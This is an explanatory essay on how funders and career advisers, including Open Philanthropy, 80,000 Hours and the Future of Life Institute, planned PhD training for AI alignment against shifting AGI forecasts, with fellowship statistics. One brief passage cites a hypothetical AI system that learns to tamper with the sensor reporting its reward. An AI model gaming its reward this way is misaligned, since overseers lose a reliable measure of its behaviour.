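# PhD Fellowships and Training Programmes That Assumed Long Careers in AI Alignment

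## Why funders planned to staff the field over decades

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse and reliability. Alignment's founders thought mainly about systems that did not yet exist, especially transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Whoever builds such systems will need to know how to align them by the time they work, so the arrival of transformative AI acts as a deadline for alignment research. Researchers use "timelines" to mean the probabilities a person or group assigns to different arrival dates.

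Very few people worked on alignment in the mid-2010s. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became the largest early funder of AI safety and is now called Coefficient Giving, reviewed the field in 2016 before committing much money. Its staff found a few organisations that worked on risks from advanced AI, most of them connected to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to direct careers and donations to where they do the most good. Few people at those organisations had substantial experience in mainstream machine learning. The staff also talked to 25 AI researchers and students with whom they had no close ties, and most had never spent significant time on these risks.

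A field that small needs new researchers, and researchers usually train by doing a PhD, which takes five to six years in the United States and about four in the United Kingdom. The degree is part of a pipeline, the sequence of advice, selection, training and hiring that turns a newcomer into a working researcher. The lag is the time between entering the pipeline and producing the first useful research. Someone who heard about alignment in 2016, applied the next year and started an American PhD in 2018 would graduate in 2023 or 2024. Students can publish useful work well before they graduate, but becoming a research lead, someone who chooses research questions and directs others, usually takes some years more. Whether such a slow route made sense depended on how much time people thought they had.

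### Ord on the timing of work

In July 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* whether an hour's work against existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) is worth more now or later. He thought it depended on the kind of work, and he described one effect that favours waiting and four that favour working sooner.

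Waiting helps because people see distant threats poorly, a condition Ord called nearsightedness. He imagined a researcher who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn that AI was not the most critical risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Nobody could blame her for not foreseeing this, but she took a risk that a later researcher, closer to the threat, would have avoided. Other things being equal, labour is therefore worth more the later it comes.

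Course setting, self-improvement and growth are worth more when done early. Course setting means choosing the direction of the whole effort, and an earlier correction affects more of the work that follows. Self-improvement lastingly raises the capacity of a person or an organisation and needs little upkeep. Ord's example is a university degree, which someone can use for more years if they take it earlier in their career. Growth is labour that brings in more labour. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much work in two or three decades, and Ord guessed that an hour spent early on persuading others to join might yield a hundred hours later, until the movement has reached the people who were easiest to interest. He warned that fast growth can also change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

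Serial depth, the last of the four, concerns tasks whose stages must be done in order, like building the floors of a skyscraper. If alignment needs a long chain of discoveries, many researchers joining in the final year cannot make up for a decade in which nobody started. Ord was least certain of this effect. The examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, and he could not say how that compared with the loss from working on the wrong problem.

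Ord based his estimate of the wait for AI on a survey of 174 experts. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a paper that the philosophers Müller and Bostrom posted to a public archive in 2025, describes the survey. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Among the most-cited AI researchers, the median was 2050. Ord took this to mean that most of the AI risk was something like 25 to 35 years away. With that much time, he thought, specific research done immediately might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while immediate work on growth or course setting might produce ten times as much. He offered both figures as plausible guesses and said that quantitative models would be very valuable.

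The weak point is treating a median date as the time available to prepare. A 50% chance by 2040 puts half the probability before 2040, so anyone who plans to be ready in 25 years accepts an even chance of being late. *Broad Timelines*, Ord's 2026 essay for Forethought, is about this kind of uncertainty. In 2014 he used the dates mainly to decide the order of work. He proposed putting more emphasis on course setting, self-improvement and growth for about a decade, then doing more research on specific risks in the decades after that. Career advice might follow the same order, with people first helping with movement building or course setting, then gathering flexible resources such as money and influence, and later doing specialist technical work.

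Ord made exceptions for early research. Some is needed to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it matter. Early papers can also earn the academic standing that later attracts mainstream researchers, and a movement that stays abstract for too long will struggle to keep its members and donors. Ord noted that in all these cases the early research is valuable for its effect on course setting, self-improvement or growth.

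A PhD in alignment falls under several of Ord's headings. It is self-improvement for the student and growth for the funder. It is also five years of specific research on a topic the student chose early, which exposes the work to the bad luck Ord described. His argument therefore supports paying for such doctorates in the 2010s as a way to train researchers, but it gives much weaker support to the dissertations themselves.

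The Global Priorities Project first published the essay. Twelve years later, a curator at the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, highlighted it again and asked whether the movement had divided its effort well in the decade after its publication. One reader replied that the movement still lacked the talent and power needed to tackle big problems. Another thought that people with short timelines took up more of the discussion than their arguments justified.

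### Open Philanthropy's plan for a research field

Open Philanthropy had a different reason for supporting field-building. Its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, wrote in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and he treated this as a reason for urgency. He said the foundation would still have worked on the cause if the chance had been negligible, but would have given it lower priority. He also thought it quite plausible that the technology was more than a century away.

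Karnofsky had once given weight to a version of the nearsightedness objection, which held that AI methods would change so much before they became transformative that early technical work would prove irrelevant. He found this much less convincing on a 20-year horizon, because existing methods might still be in use. Conversations about open technical problems also persuaded him that there was plenty worth doing regardless of when transformative AI arrived. One problem he mentioned was a system that learns to maximise a reward signal and discovers that it can tamper with the sensor that reports the reward.

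He most wanted to fund people. He argued that even if particular projects failed, having more technically strong people who had thought about the risks would be useful later, and that philanthropists are well placed to give steady support while a field grows. He called this activity "necessarily slow". His list of intended grants included "pipeline building", meaning fellowships and similar programmes for people who would know both machine learning and its risks in depth.

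Dewey (2017), the foundation's programme officer for AI risks, explained the plan most fully in a talk the following year. He asked his audience to imagine transformative AI arriving early and somewhat by surprise, when few people had spent much of their careers on its dangers. He then asked them to imagine it arriving after a profession had existed for a while, with members who knew and criticised one another's work. Dewey thought good outcomes were much more likely in the second case, so the foundation would try to make the relevant fields larger and better. Growth was also a practical goal because a funder can track it, whereas nobody can run repeated trials on the long-run course of civilisation.

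Dewey believed that the people with the right skills for alignment were already in machine learning departments. But a field needs professors who can host students, students who want to work on the problems, and workshops where both can meet, and each is hard to get without the others. The foundation had started with large grants to groups led by senior academics, including Stuart Russell's at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal, and had so far supported students mainly through their professors. It now hoped to offer a fellowship directly to PhD students. Dewey was "quite bullish" about this and expected much of the best research to come from students who had encountered the problems early in their careers and had the freedom to try many approaches.

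Dewey thought it obvious that field-building could pay off if the community built up over many decades. He claimed that it was also among the best ways to prepare experts in case artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do anything a human can) arrived early, since PhD students already had many of the necessary skills. In 2017, however, "early" meant within 20 years or so, and the foundation asked whether its grants would be useful if AGI came in that time. A student who began a six-year PhD in 2018 would still have had twelve years to work before 2036, and Dewey put the chance of AGI by then at "greater than 10%". That figure is a minimum, but people who held it could still reasonably regard a six-year degree as quick enough.

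Karnofsky's annual reviews were similarly unhurried. *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* reported about $40 million for AI risks, including $30 million for the AI developer OpenAI and $6.5 million for three technical research groups. It repeated an earlier expectation that most grants would take several years to have a noticeable effect, if they had any. A year later, *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* reported that the foundation had decided to hold more money in reserve while it worked out its priorities. The foundation tentatively expected to put large sums into work on the long-run future, but Karnofsky judged that such work was generally less ready to use more money than the alternatives. He also listed the chance of transformative AI by 2036 among the debatable views his staff should examine properly.

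That examination was still going on when Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, welcomed the second class of the AI Fellowship, Open Philanthropy's programme for funding PhD students. The research team had by then dropped its other questions about AI to study whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades, and it had three unfinished drafts.

### How far the forecasts moved

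The change in expectations is easiest to follow on Metaculus, a site that combines forecasts from anyone who submits one. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* opened in August 2020. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, forecasters in 2020 typically expected AGI to be about 50 years away. By February 2025 the median forecast was April 2030, about five years away.

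The forecast had moved from around 2070 to 2030 in less than five years. A student who started a PhD in 2020 and believed the typical forecast could expect more than 40 years of work after graduating. By the time that student graduated, the same site's forecasts would have implied four or five years.

Metaculus is an imperfect gauge. 80,000 Hours points out that the question requires general robotic skills, which may make the date too late, and ignores the ability to carry out long projects, which may make it too early. The forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI. The date has moved in both directions. It had drifted back to 2033 by February 2026, but the median was November 2030 in July 2026.

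Forecasts by AI researchers as a group moved less. 80,000 Hours cites Katja Grace, who asked thousands of researchers with recent AI papers when machines would do every task better or more cheaply than humans. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for a 50% chance came forward by 13 years, a large jump, but only to 2047. That lies between the two dates Ord had in 2014, though the comparison is rough because the survey he used had different definitions. Researchers as a group expected less remaining time than in 2014 mostly because years had passed.

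By late 2026, forecasts varied widely. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI good enough to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Their main influence was an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

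The panel surveyed in April and May for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) was at the long end of the range. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happened, expected it in 2050. The panel used a strict definition of AGI, under which the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The most-cited researchers in the survey Ord relied on had also given 2050. Ord, writing for Forethought, put his own median for transformative AI at 2038.

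Recent experience counts against the late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of events and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. But he also finds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Forecasters who were badly wrong about mathematics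 could therefore still be right that AI will take a long time to do everyone's job.

The pipeline's output can be counted at the end of 2022 and again in December 2026. At the end of 2022, ChatGPT had just appeared, and the researchers' median forecast was about to move 13 years earlier. Open Philanthropy had chosen its last class of AI Fellows, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, had begun the Buterin PhD Fellowship. A student who started an American PhD in 2018 was a little over four years in and, at the usual pace, had not yet graduated. By December 2026, that student had had time to graduate and work for two or three years.

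## What career advisers told aspiring researchers

The main source of advice within effective altruism on whether to start a doctorate was 80,000 Hours, a non-profit named after the number of working hours in an average career. It publishes guides to particular careers, runs a podcast and offers free coaching. Between 2015 and 2026 it repeatedly advised people on how to prepare for work on alignment, and its advice changed less than the forecasts did.

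### The doctorate becomes the standard route

80,000 Hours published the first guide in December 2015, when it still called the field AI risk research. *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks*, a summary of that guide, described a PhD as "a natural next step" that people could sometimes skip. The staff had interviewed leading academics, managers at AI companies and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Some employers had more trouble finding suitable researchers than raising money, though the staff warned that this was recent and might reverse. For technical work, they looked for people who could do well in one of the top 20 PhD or master's programmes in computer science or mathematics.

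The summary included no estimate of how long the route would take or when advanced AI would arrive. The staff deferred to other authors, including Nick Bostrom, on whether the problem was pressing. Readers therefore had to supply their own timelines, and even short ones at that time left enough years for a doctorate. In his essay for Forethought, Ord recalls that before ChatGPT "short timelines" meant about 10 to 20 years. Someone who held that view in 2015 expected AGI between 2025 and 2035, so a six-year degree begun in 2016 would have left them three to thirteen years to work before AGI arrived.

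In June 2017, 80,000 Hours' *Machine Learning PhDs* gave more definite advice, presenting the degree as one of the best available to people with a quantitative background who wanted to do good. British PhDs were shorter than American ones but often required a master's first, so either route took about six years after an undergraduate degree. The staff preferred two-year master's degrees because they left more time for research. Admission depended almost entirely on proof of research ability, so the staff told students to aim for one or two publications before applying, and to delay graduating if they had not completed a paper.

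The guide recommended machine learning as a field to understand "for the coming decades". It listed the length of a PhD as a downside. The staff were concerned about years of low pay and the risk of dropping out and losing most of the degree's value, but did not consider that a graduate might finish too late to help.

The organisation called its guide a shallow investigation. Its staff had talked mainly to people who had finished machine learning PhDs or were doing them at top universities. Such people can explain how to get into a programme, but they are poorly placed to judge whether someone else would do better without the degree.

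*Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast interview published that March, gave the fullest account of the academic route, which Leike had taken himself. He had studied mathematics and computer science in Germany, taken a master's, done a PhD in Australia and spent about six months as a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford before the AI company DeepMind hired him. At the time of the interview he worked on DeepMind's small technical safety team.

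Leike gave listeners much the same advice. They should choose harder undergraduate courses over easier ones, publish at least one paper before applying for a PhD, and find a supervisor with time for them, probably not the most famous one. They should meet future colleagues at the big machine learning conferences, after reading their papers. Then they should do the PhD and get hired. He expected the PhD to take about as long as the 2017 guide had said.

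Leike recommended the degree because employers could not find enough people who had it. DeepMind wanted to hire more researchers who had a machine learning PhD or equivalent experience and were also excited about safety. Leike said employers did not really care about the PhD itself, which he described as a package of useful research skills. Whether people can learn those skills elsewhere is disputed, but he named some alternatives, such as a residency at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. Research engineers, who build and run the experiments, did not strictly need the degree.

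Leike also thought newcomers worried too much about getting into safety research quickly and too little about building skills. In his view, people who tried to work independently early on tended not to succeed. He advised switching to safety once they felt confident in their abilities, perhaps in the later years of the PhD or after it. This advice lengthens the lag, since a student who began a doctorate in 2018 might not have started alignment research until 2021 or 2022. Leike did not tie the advice to any date for AGI. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, was a little more cautious, and said that 80,000 Hours was often reluctant to recommend PhDs to people who were unsure about the field.

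### Two engineers who left their PhDs

In November the same podcast described a much faster route. For *PhD or programming?*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed Daniel Ziegler and Catherine Olsson, who had both left doctorates for engineering jobs at OpenAI.

Ziegler had a computer science degree from MIT and had done research on proving software correct, but he had almost no experience with machine learning. Stanford admitted him to a machine learning PhD anyway. He went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot to catch up on and no research plan of his own that he thought would make a big difference. A medical scare, which turned out to be a false alarm, gave him another reason to stop and think.

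Ziegler decided in January 2018 to become a research engineer. *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a guide Olsson wrote for 80,000 Hours to accompany the interview, describes how he prepared. He asked Dario Amodei, then the head of OpenAI's safety team, what he should learn. He then spent about six weeks full time on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. He and a housemate read 20 to 30 papers from a list of key works and rebuilt a handful of the main algorithms from scratch. Each algorithm took them two to ten days, and they tested it on very easy tasks before trying Atari games. They kept fixing bugs in one algorithm until it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's version. OpenAI hired Ziegler, and MIRI also offered him a job.

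Olsson left New York University with a master's after three years of a PhD in computational neuroscience. She had found the work solitary and the feedback slow, and she had no particular result she wanted to achieve. In 2016 she wrote to Greg Brockman at OpenAI, whom she knew slightly from MIT. She did a trial project in the afternoons and evenings, got a job as a software engineer, and had moved to Google Brain by the time of the interview. She advised people not to go straight from an undergraduate degree into a PhD without first finding out how they work when nobody sets their tasks.

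Both left because of motivation and fit, and neither argued that AGI was too close for a PhD. Olsson based her case for the faster route on what employers needed in 2018. Engineers could already work on some problems, and OpenAI and MIRI were hiring people with no machine learning experience to do so. Other problems had no agreed methods and still needed researchers who could work out how to approach them. For jobs that did require machine learning, she estimated that someone who already knew the basics and could pass a software engineering interview at Google would need at least 200 hours of focused preparation, or about five full-time weeks.

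Ziegler's six weeks were therefore the last stage of a longer preparation. He was already a strong programmer with an MIT degree, and Stanford had just accepted him for a PhD. His job also differed from the one Leike described. He often chose the next experiment himself, but on larger questions he mostly carried out research scientists' ideas. Olsson said she was not yet strong at choosing and leading a research direction. Both had become contributors quickly, but becoming research leads might still take them years.

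80,000 Hours kept its main recommendation, but the current text of its PhD guide mentions two interviewees who dropped out and quickly found valuable engineering jobs, and suggests that others might get a less senior industry job within a year. In February 2022 its staff added a note to Olsson's guide saying that AI safety seemed to need software engineers even more than in 2018, and that applicants needed to know less about safety than the guide implied.

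### The PhD and the question of timelines

In November 2021 the organisation's co-founder posted a new review, *AI Safety researcher career review* (Todd, 2021), to the Effective Altruism Forum. Todd wrote that powerful systems might arrive "in the next few decades" and that the first step was usually a PhD in machine learning at a good university. Universities and DeepMind offered a large share of the best research positions and were likely to require the degree. Engineers could do a master's or train in industry.

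The review profiled Ziegler, Olsson and Chris Olah as examples of the career, and none of them had finished a PhD. Olah had no undergraduate degree either, and had got into Google Brain through an internship after working on machine learning by himself. Unlike Ziegler and Olsson, he does not fit the advice to engineers, because he went on to lead research at Anthropic on what happens inside neural networks.

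One reader of the forum post later objected to the advice on PhDs. They had heard from a few people that it might no longer hold, most recently in a newer 80,000 Hours interview with Leike. They asked for more about other routes and about what a student could do with those years instead of a PhD, given plausible timelines.

The July 2023 review discussed timelines. In *Career review*, the version he recorded for the podcast, Hilton (2023) gave different advice to aspiring research leads and contributors. A PhD was practically the default for research leads, because it gives practice in setting and carrying out a research agenda and the vast majority of leads have a PhD. Most contributors did not need one and could often learn more as engineers. A contributor could also grow into a research lead, and the line between the two jobs was blurring at some large companies. Exceptionally talented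 people from other quantitative fields had sometimes moved into AI safety in less than a year.

Hilton wrote that a PhD takes four to six years and that getting into a top machine learning programme had become harder. An applicant would probably need to be first author of a workshop paper and third author of a paper at a major conference, and might have to spend a year or two as a research assistant to get there. The full route could therefore take five to eight years, so someone who started in the summer of 2023 would graduate between 2028 and 2031.

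He thought it plausible that transformative AI would arrive by the end of the 2030s, but argued that the decision to do a PhD "doesn't depend (much) on timelines". His main argument was that people differ greatly in how well they suit particular roles, and roles differ greatly in their impact, so choosing the right path would usually gain more than the delay would lose. He gave no figures for either effect. The argument also helps least with hard choices, because a student who would do equally well in a PhD and an engineering job gains no better fit from the PhD but still faces the delay.

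Hilton's point that a PhD is not a pure delay is stronger. Newcomers spend much of their first two years learning in any job, and students can do useful research. He thought that with a good supervisor and topic, a student's work might be at least as good as what they would do elsewhere at that stage. But this depends on students working on alignment from early in the degree, which is hard to do while following Leike's 2018 advice to build general skills first and switch later.

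Hilton added that a student who learned that less time remained could easily drop out. Six years earlier, the guide to PhDs had warned that students who drop out lose most of the value of the degree. Both may be right, since leaving can be easy even when the student loses a lot by it. The student loses little if an employer already wants their skills, as OpenAI did with Ziegler and Olsson, or if the university awards a master's to students who leave, as Leike said American universities do after about two years.

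The advice on PhDs had barely changed by August 2026. 80,000 Hours' review *AI safety technical research* still contained the heading about timelines, the figure of four to six years and the sentence about the end of the 2030s, though the staff had updated the names of organisations and training courses. They also argued that uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive reduces the expected harm from delay. That is true for someone whose best guess falls just before graduation, because a spread of dates gives them a chance of more time, but for someone whose best guess is 30 years away, the same spread adds a chance of finishing too late. For a fuller treatment, the staff referred readers to their colleague Alex Lawsen, who had tried to calculate the trade-off.

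The statement that transformative AI could plausibly arrive by the end of the 2030s was still correct in 2026, but it had become a poor guide to what forecasters expected, since the Metaculus median for AGI was by then late 2030. A reader who started the full route in August 2026 would graduate between 2031 and 2034. In 2023, most readers could expect to finish a PhD and then work for some years within the period the statement described.

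### How many people followed the advice

80,000 Hours has given only rough numbers for how many people it advised. In the guide to PhDs, the staff reported that they had coached dozens of people who were considering one. By the 2021 review, they had advised more than 100 people on becoming safety researchers, several of whom were working at leading centres such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Berkeley. Neither figure shows how many people started a PhD, how many finished, or what they would have done without the advice. The figures also leave out everyone who read the guides but never asked for coaching.

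The other evidence 80,000 Hours had came from people who chose to report that it had helped them. In the November 2018 episode, Wiblin asked listeners to fill in a survey if 80,000 Hours had changed their career plans, and explained that donors needed to hear such stories to keep funding the organisation. People who are pleased with their decision are more likely to answer such a survey than a student who took the advice, spent four years on an unhelpful topic and left the field.

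The influence could still have been large because the field was small. Hilton estimated that about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI in 2022, with a 90% confidence range of 76 to 536. If just 30 of the people whom 80,000 Hours had advised by 2021 took up this work, they would have made up about a tenth of the field.

Todd recalled in 2026 that 80,000 Hours had once told its readers it was a good time to start working on AI. This was around 2015 or 2016, after OpenAI was founded and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. He said that people who acted on this are now often in senior positions at the main non-profits, in safety research teams and in governments, and he almost wished he had done so himself. The people he remembers are likely to be those who succeeded, and he did not say how many of them had done PhDs.

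### Todd's advice in 2026

These remarks come from an interview that 80,000 Hours published for the release of Todd's book about careers. His colleague Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded it on 7 May 2026 and asked how anyone could give career advice without knowing whether people had three years to act or thirty.

Todd answered with three scenarios. In the fastest, AI companies automate their own research within a couple of years, and AGI follows between about 2028 and 2030. In the middle one, bottlenecks delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop producing gains, more computing power becomes too expensive, and progress stalls, possibly for several decades. He told another interviewer, Jay Michaelson, that there was at least a one-in-three chance of far more powerful AI within two to five years.

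The longer the wait, the more a person gains from building skills and exploring options first. Some people argue for acting as if the fastest scenario were certain. They reason that the world would be least prepared for it, so each person's work would count for more, and that anyone who turned out to be wrong could adjust later. Todd countered with the example of a student who might not have graduated by 2029. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. The student might do better to prepare for the middle scenario and accept the risk of being too late.

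Todd concluded that people should plan for a date somewhat later than the fastest scenario. He thought young people should lean towards the middle scenario, while established people, who have less to gain from further preparation, can concentrate on the fastest. He said the best year to aim for is where a person's rising ability to help crosses the falling value of each contribution, but this is not quite right. If impact is ability multiplied by the value of a contribution, another year of preparation increases impact as long as the proportional gain in ability outweighs the proportional fall in value, wherever the two curves cross. The range of 10 to 100 is a rough guess about government careers, and Todd gave no such figure for a PhD.

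The route Todd recommended into the field takes months. A newcomer starts with a crash course on the main problems, organisations and views about timelines, such as the 80,000 Hours reading list or a course from the training organisation BlueDot. They then choose a broad kind of work and talk to as many people in it as possible. Todd suggested asking these people what to do next to be best placed for a particular job in three months. The newcomer then applies for jobs and for fellowships, which last from three months to two years, and uses any spare time to produce a piece of work to show employers. An 80,000 Hours adviser has written a similar three-month guide.

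These steps do not include a PhD, but Todd was also discussing a much wider set of jobs than the earlier guides had covered. He said that more technical researchers would still be useful, but that many organisations were short of people to handle operations, communications and policy. People without a background in AI, he said, could get into such roles in a couple of months. Taking one of these roles was not a quicker way to become a research lead. Three months later, Todd's organisation still advised in writing that people who wanted to lead research should do a PhD by default.

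The planning horizon did change. Todd said there was now a case for "quite a bit of urgency", especially compared with ten years earlier, when he and his colleagues had thought timelines were much longer. He warned that many of the jobs were very competitive, and advised people who received no offers to spend a year or two learning a useful skill at, say, a start-up or a government department. Someone who started doing that in the summer of 2026 would be looking for work in the field again in 2027 or 2028, when Todd's fastest scenario would already be under way.

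## How two PhD fellowships chose and paid their fellows

The PhD that 80,000 Hours recommended takes about five years. Universities and supervisors often fund students throughout, but may require them to teach or work on a particular grant in return. Open Philanthropy began to pay students directly in May 2018, when it named the first class of its AI Fellowship. The Future of Life Institute followed in 2022 with the Buterin PhD Fellowship. The two programmes offered almost the same money, but Open Philanthropy let its fellows study anything within AI, while the Future of Life Institute paid only for research on preventing an existential catastrophe.

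### What the AI Fellowship offered

Students applied in October, and Open Philanthropy announced its choices the following April or May. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), a notice for graduate students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, gives the terms for the class of 2021. Full-time PhD students in AI or machine learning could apply from any country. Each year, the fellowship paid a fellow's tuition and fees and provided a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research costs. The support ran from the year of selection through the fifth year of the PhD. Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* gives the same terms for the previous round.

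The programme therefore paid for whatever remained of a degree. A student who won a place just before starting could expect five years of support, and one who won it at the end of the second year, three. The last class got a slightly more generous offer. In *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a message to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list, Bergal (2021) promised up to five years of support with the possibility of renewal. She invited both current students and people about to start a PhD, though earlier classes had already included a few who were about to start.

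Open Philanthropy first set out its four selection criteria in *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* and repeated them for every later class. Applicants needed an excellent academic record, technical knowledge, the ability to reason carefully, and a desire to centre their research on the large-scale, long-run effects of AI on the world. A student could meet the last criterion without a plan for alignment research or any experience of it.

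The foundation also gave fellows what it called a "broad mandate". They were to think through which kinds of research were likely to be most valuable, discuss this with other students and professors, and then do whatever they thought most likely to improve outcomes from AI. Under the 2020 notice, applicants could choose any research topic within AI. Dewey had wanted students to have this freedom. It was also a sensible response to the nearsightedness Ord had described, because a funder that could not tell in 2018 which problems would matter in 2025 had good reason not to choose them for its students. But the terms also allowed a fellow to take the money for five years and never work on alignment.

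Because the foundation set no rule about topics, it had to rely on selection and on the influence of other fellows. It planned one or two gatherings a year where fellows could get to know each other and their work, and meet researchers with similar interests. Its stated aim was a community with "a culture of trust, debate, excitement, and intellectual excellence". The announcement of the 2022 class repeated this aim but did not mention the gatherings.

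Dewey was responsible for the grants to the first four classes. For the 2020 class he shared the job with Catherine Olsson, who had left her own PhD to become an engineer.

Bergal told students who already had funding that they were welcome to apply if the programme's mission and community appealed to them, so Open Philanthropy was not trying to reserve its money for people who could not otherwise do a PhD. Some fellows did have other support. Clare Lyle, of the 2020 class, was at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar, and Lydia Liu, of the 2019 class, had received a Microsoft fellowship. Most of the others were already enrolled at leading universities and would probably have finished their degrees anyway, but the fellowship could change what they worked on and whom they talked to. That makes its effect harder to judge than that of a scholarship for people who would otherwise have had to take a job.

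### Five classes between 2018 and 2022

Open Philanthropy chose 41 fellows in all. The table's acceptance rates and amounts per fellow are calculated from the foundation's figures. Where it reported only "more than" some number of applicants, the rate is an upper limit.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Acceptance rate | Amount | Amount per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | over 180 | under 3.9% | $1.245m | $178,000 |
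| 2019 | 8 | over 175 | under 4.6% | $2.325m | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | over 380 | under 2.7% | $2.3m | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | 1.3% | $1.0m | $200,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | not stated | unknown | $1.84m | $167,000 |
| All | 41 | | | $8.71m | $212,000 |

Applications more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, but the next class was half the size, and about one applicant in 80 got in. The programme's small size and its interest in the long-term effects of AI seem to have put off few students. The foundation could have run a much larger fellowship if it had thought more of the applicants were good enough, or if it had wanted to spend more. The whole programme cost $8.7 million, about a fifth of what Open Philanthropy had given for AI risks in 2017 alone.

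The 2021 figures conflict. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* reports about $1.0 million recommended for four researchers, but the same page has biographies of five. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, reports five fellows and $1.3 million. The extra $300,000 is about what one more fellow would have cost, so the most likely explanation is that the total gained or lost one fellow and only one of the two sites updated its text. The table counts the five people with biographies. If the Good Ventures amount is right, that class cost $260,000 per fellow and the whole programme about $9.0 million.

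The mismatch is smaller for the first class. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists $1.135 million, $110,000 less than Open Philanthropy does. All these amounts were estimates, since nobody knew future tuition or exchange rates.

The cost per fellow varied mainly with tuition and with how much of the degree remained. The stipend and research money alone came to $250,000 over five years. The 2018 average of $178,000 would have covered about three and a half years of these payments even with no tuition, so the typical fellow that year must have been well into the degree. The 2019 average of $291,000 could have covered three years of the same payments plus tuition of $47,000 a year.

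Another reason the 2022 figure is low is that Open Philanthropy split the cost of five of the eleven fellows evenly with the Future of Life Institute. If the $1.84 million covers only Open Philanthropy's share, it paid for the equivalent of eight and a half full places at about $216,000 each, which is close to the average for the whole programme.

Dewey had said that the people with the right skills were already in machine learning departments, and the foundation found 23 of its 41 fellows in two of them, at Berkeley and Stanford. Students in any country could apply, but 30 of the fellows were at American universities. The other 11 were in Britain, Switzerland, Canada and Germany.

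### How far along the fellows were

Open Philanthropy published a short biography of each fellow, which usually gives the university, the supervisor and the topic. Six fellows had not yet started their PhDs when they won the award. Three others were in their first year, four in their second and one, Adam Gleave, in his fifth. The other 27 were already doing a PhD, but their biographies don't give their year of study.

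Some of those 27 were already far along. Noam Brown, in the 2018 class, had created Libratus, the first AI to defeat top human players in no-limit poker. Chris Maddison, also in the 2018 class, was a research scientist at DeepMind as well as a student at Oxford, and had helped found the AlphaGo project. Max Simchowitz, in the 2019 class, had finished his first degree four years earlier.

So 35 of the 41 were already in the academic pipeline, which considerably shortened the wait for them to finish. Aditi Raghunathan was in her second year in May 2018, so her fifth year would end in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared. A newcomer who won a place at the same time would finish the fifth year in 2023. Supporting people who would finish sooner was an advantage for a funder worried about early transformative AI.

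But an advanced student has usually settled on a supervisor and a research area, and a fellowship that begins in the third year of a degree is less likely to change either. The programme could still affect what these fellows did after their PhDs.

Three of the eleven fellows in the last class, that of 2022, had not yet started their PhDs, compared with three of the thirty before them. The three from 2022 were all among the fellows whose costs Open Philanthropy shared with the Future of Life Institute. Five years of study would take them to 2027. In late 2026, some forecasters expected AI to be able to replace a company's human AI researchers by then.

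### What they were studying when they won

The biographies also allow a rough count of research topics. In the table below, a fellow counts under alignment if the biography mentions work on making AI systems learn or pursue what people value, want or intend. The other fellows count under their main topic. Robustness means that a system works safely and reliably on unfamiliar inputs or inputs designed to mislead it. Fairness here includes other effects on society, and interpretability means working out what happens inside a model.

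| Class | Alignment | Robustness | Fairness | Interpretability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2019 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2020 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2021 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2022 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 13 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 16 |

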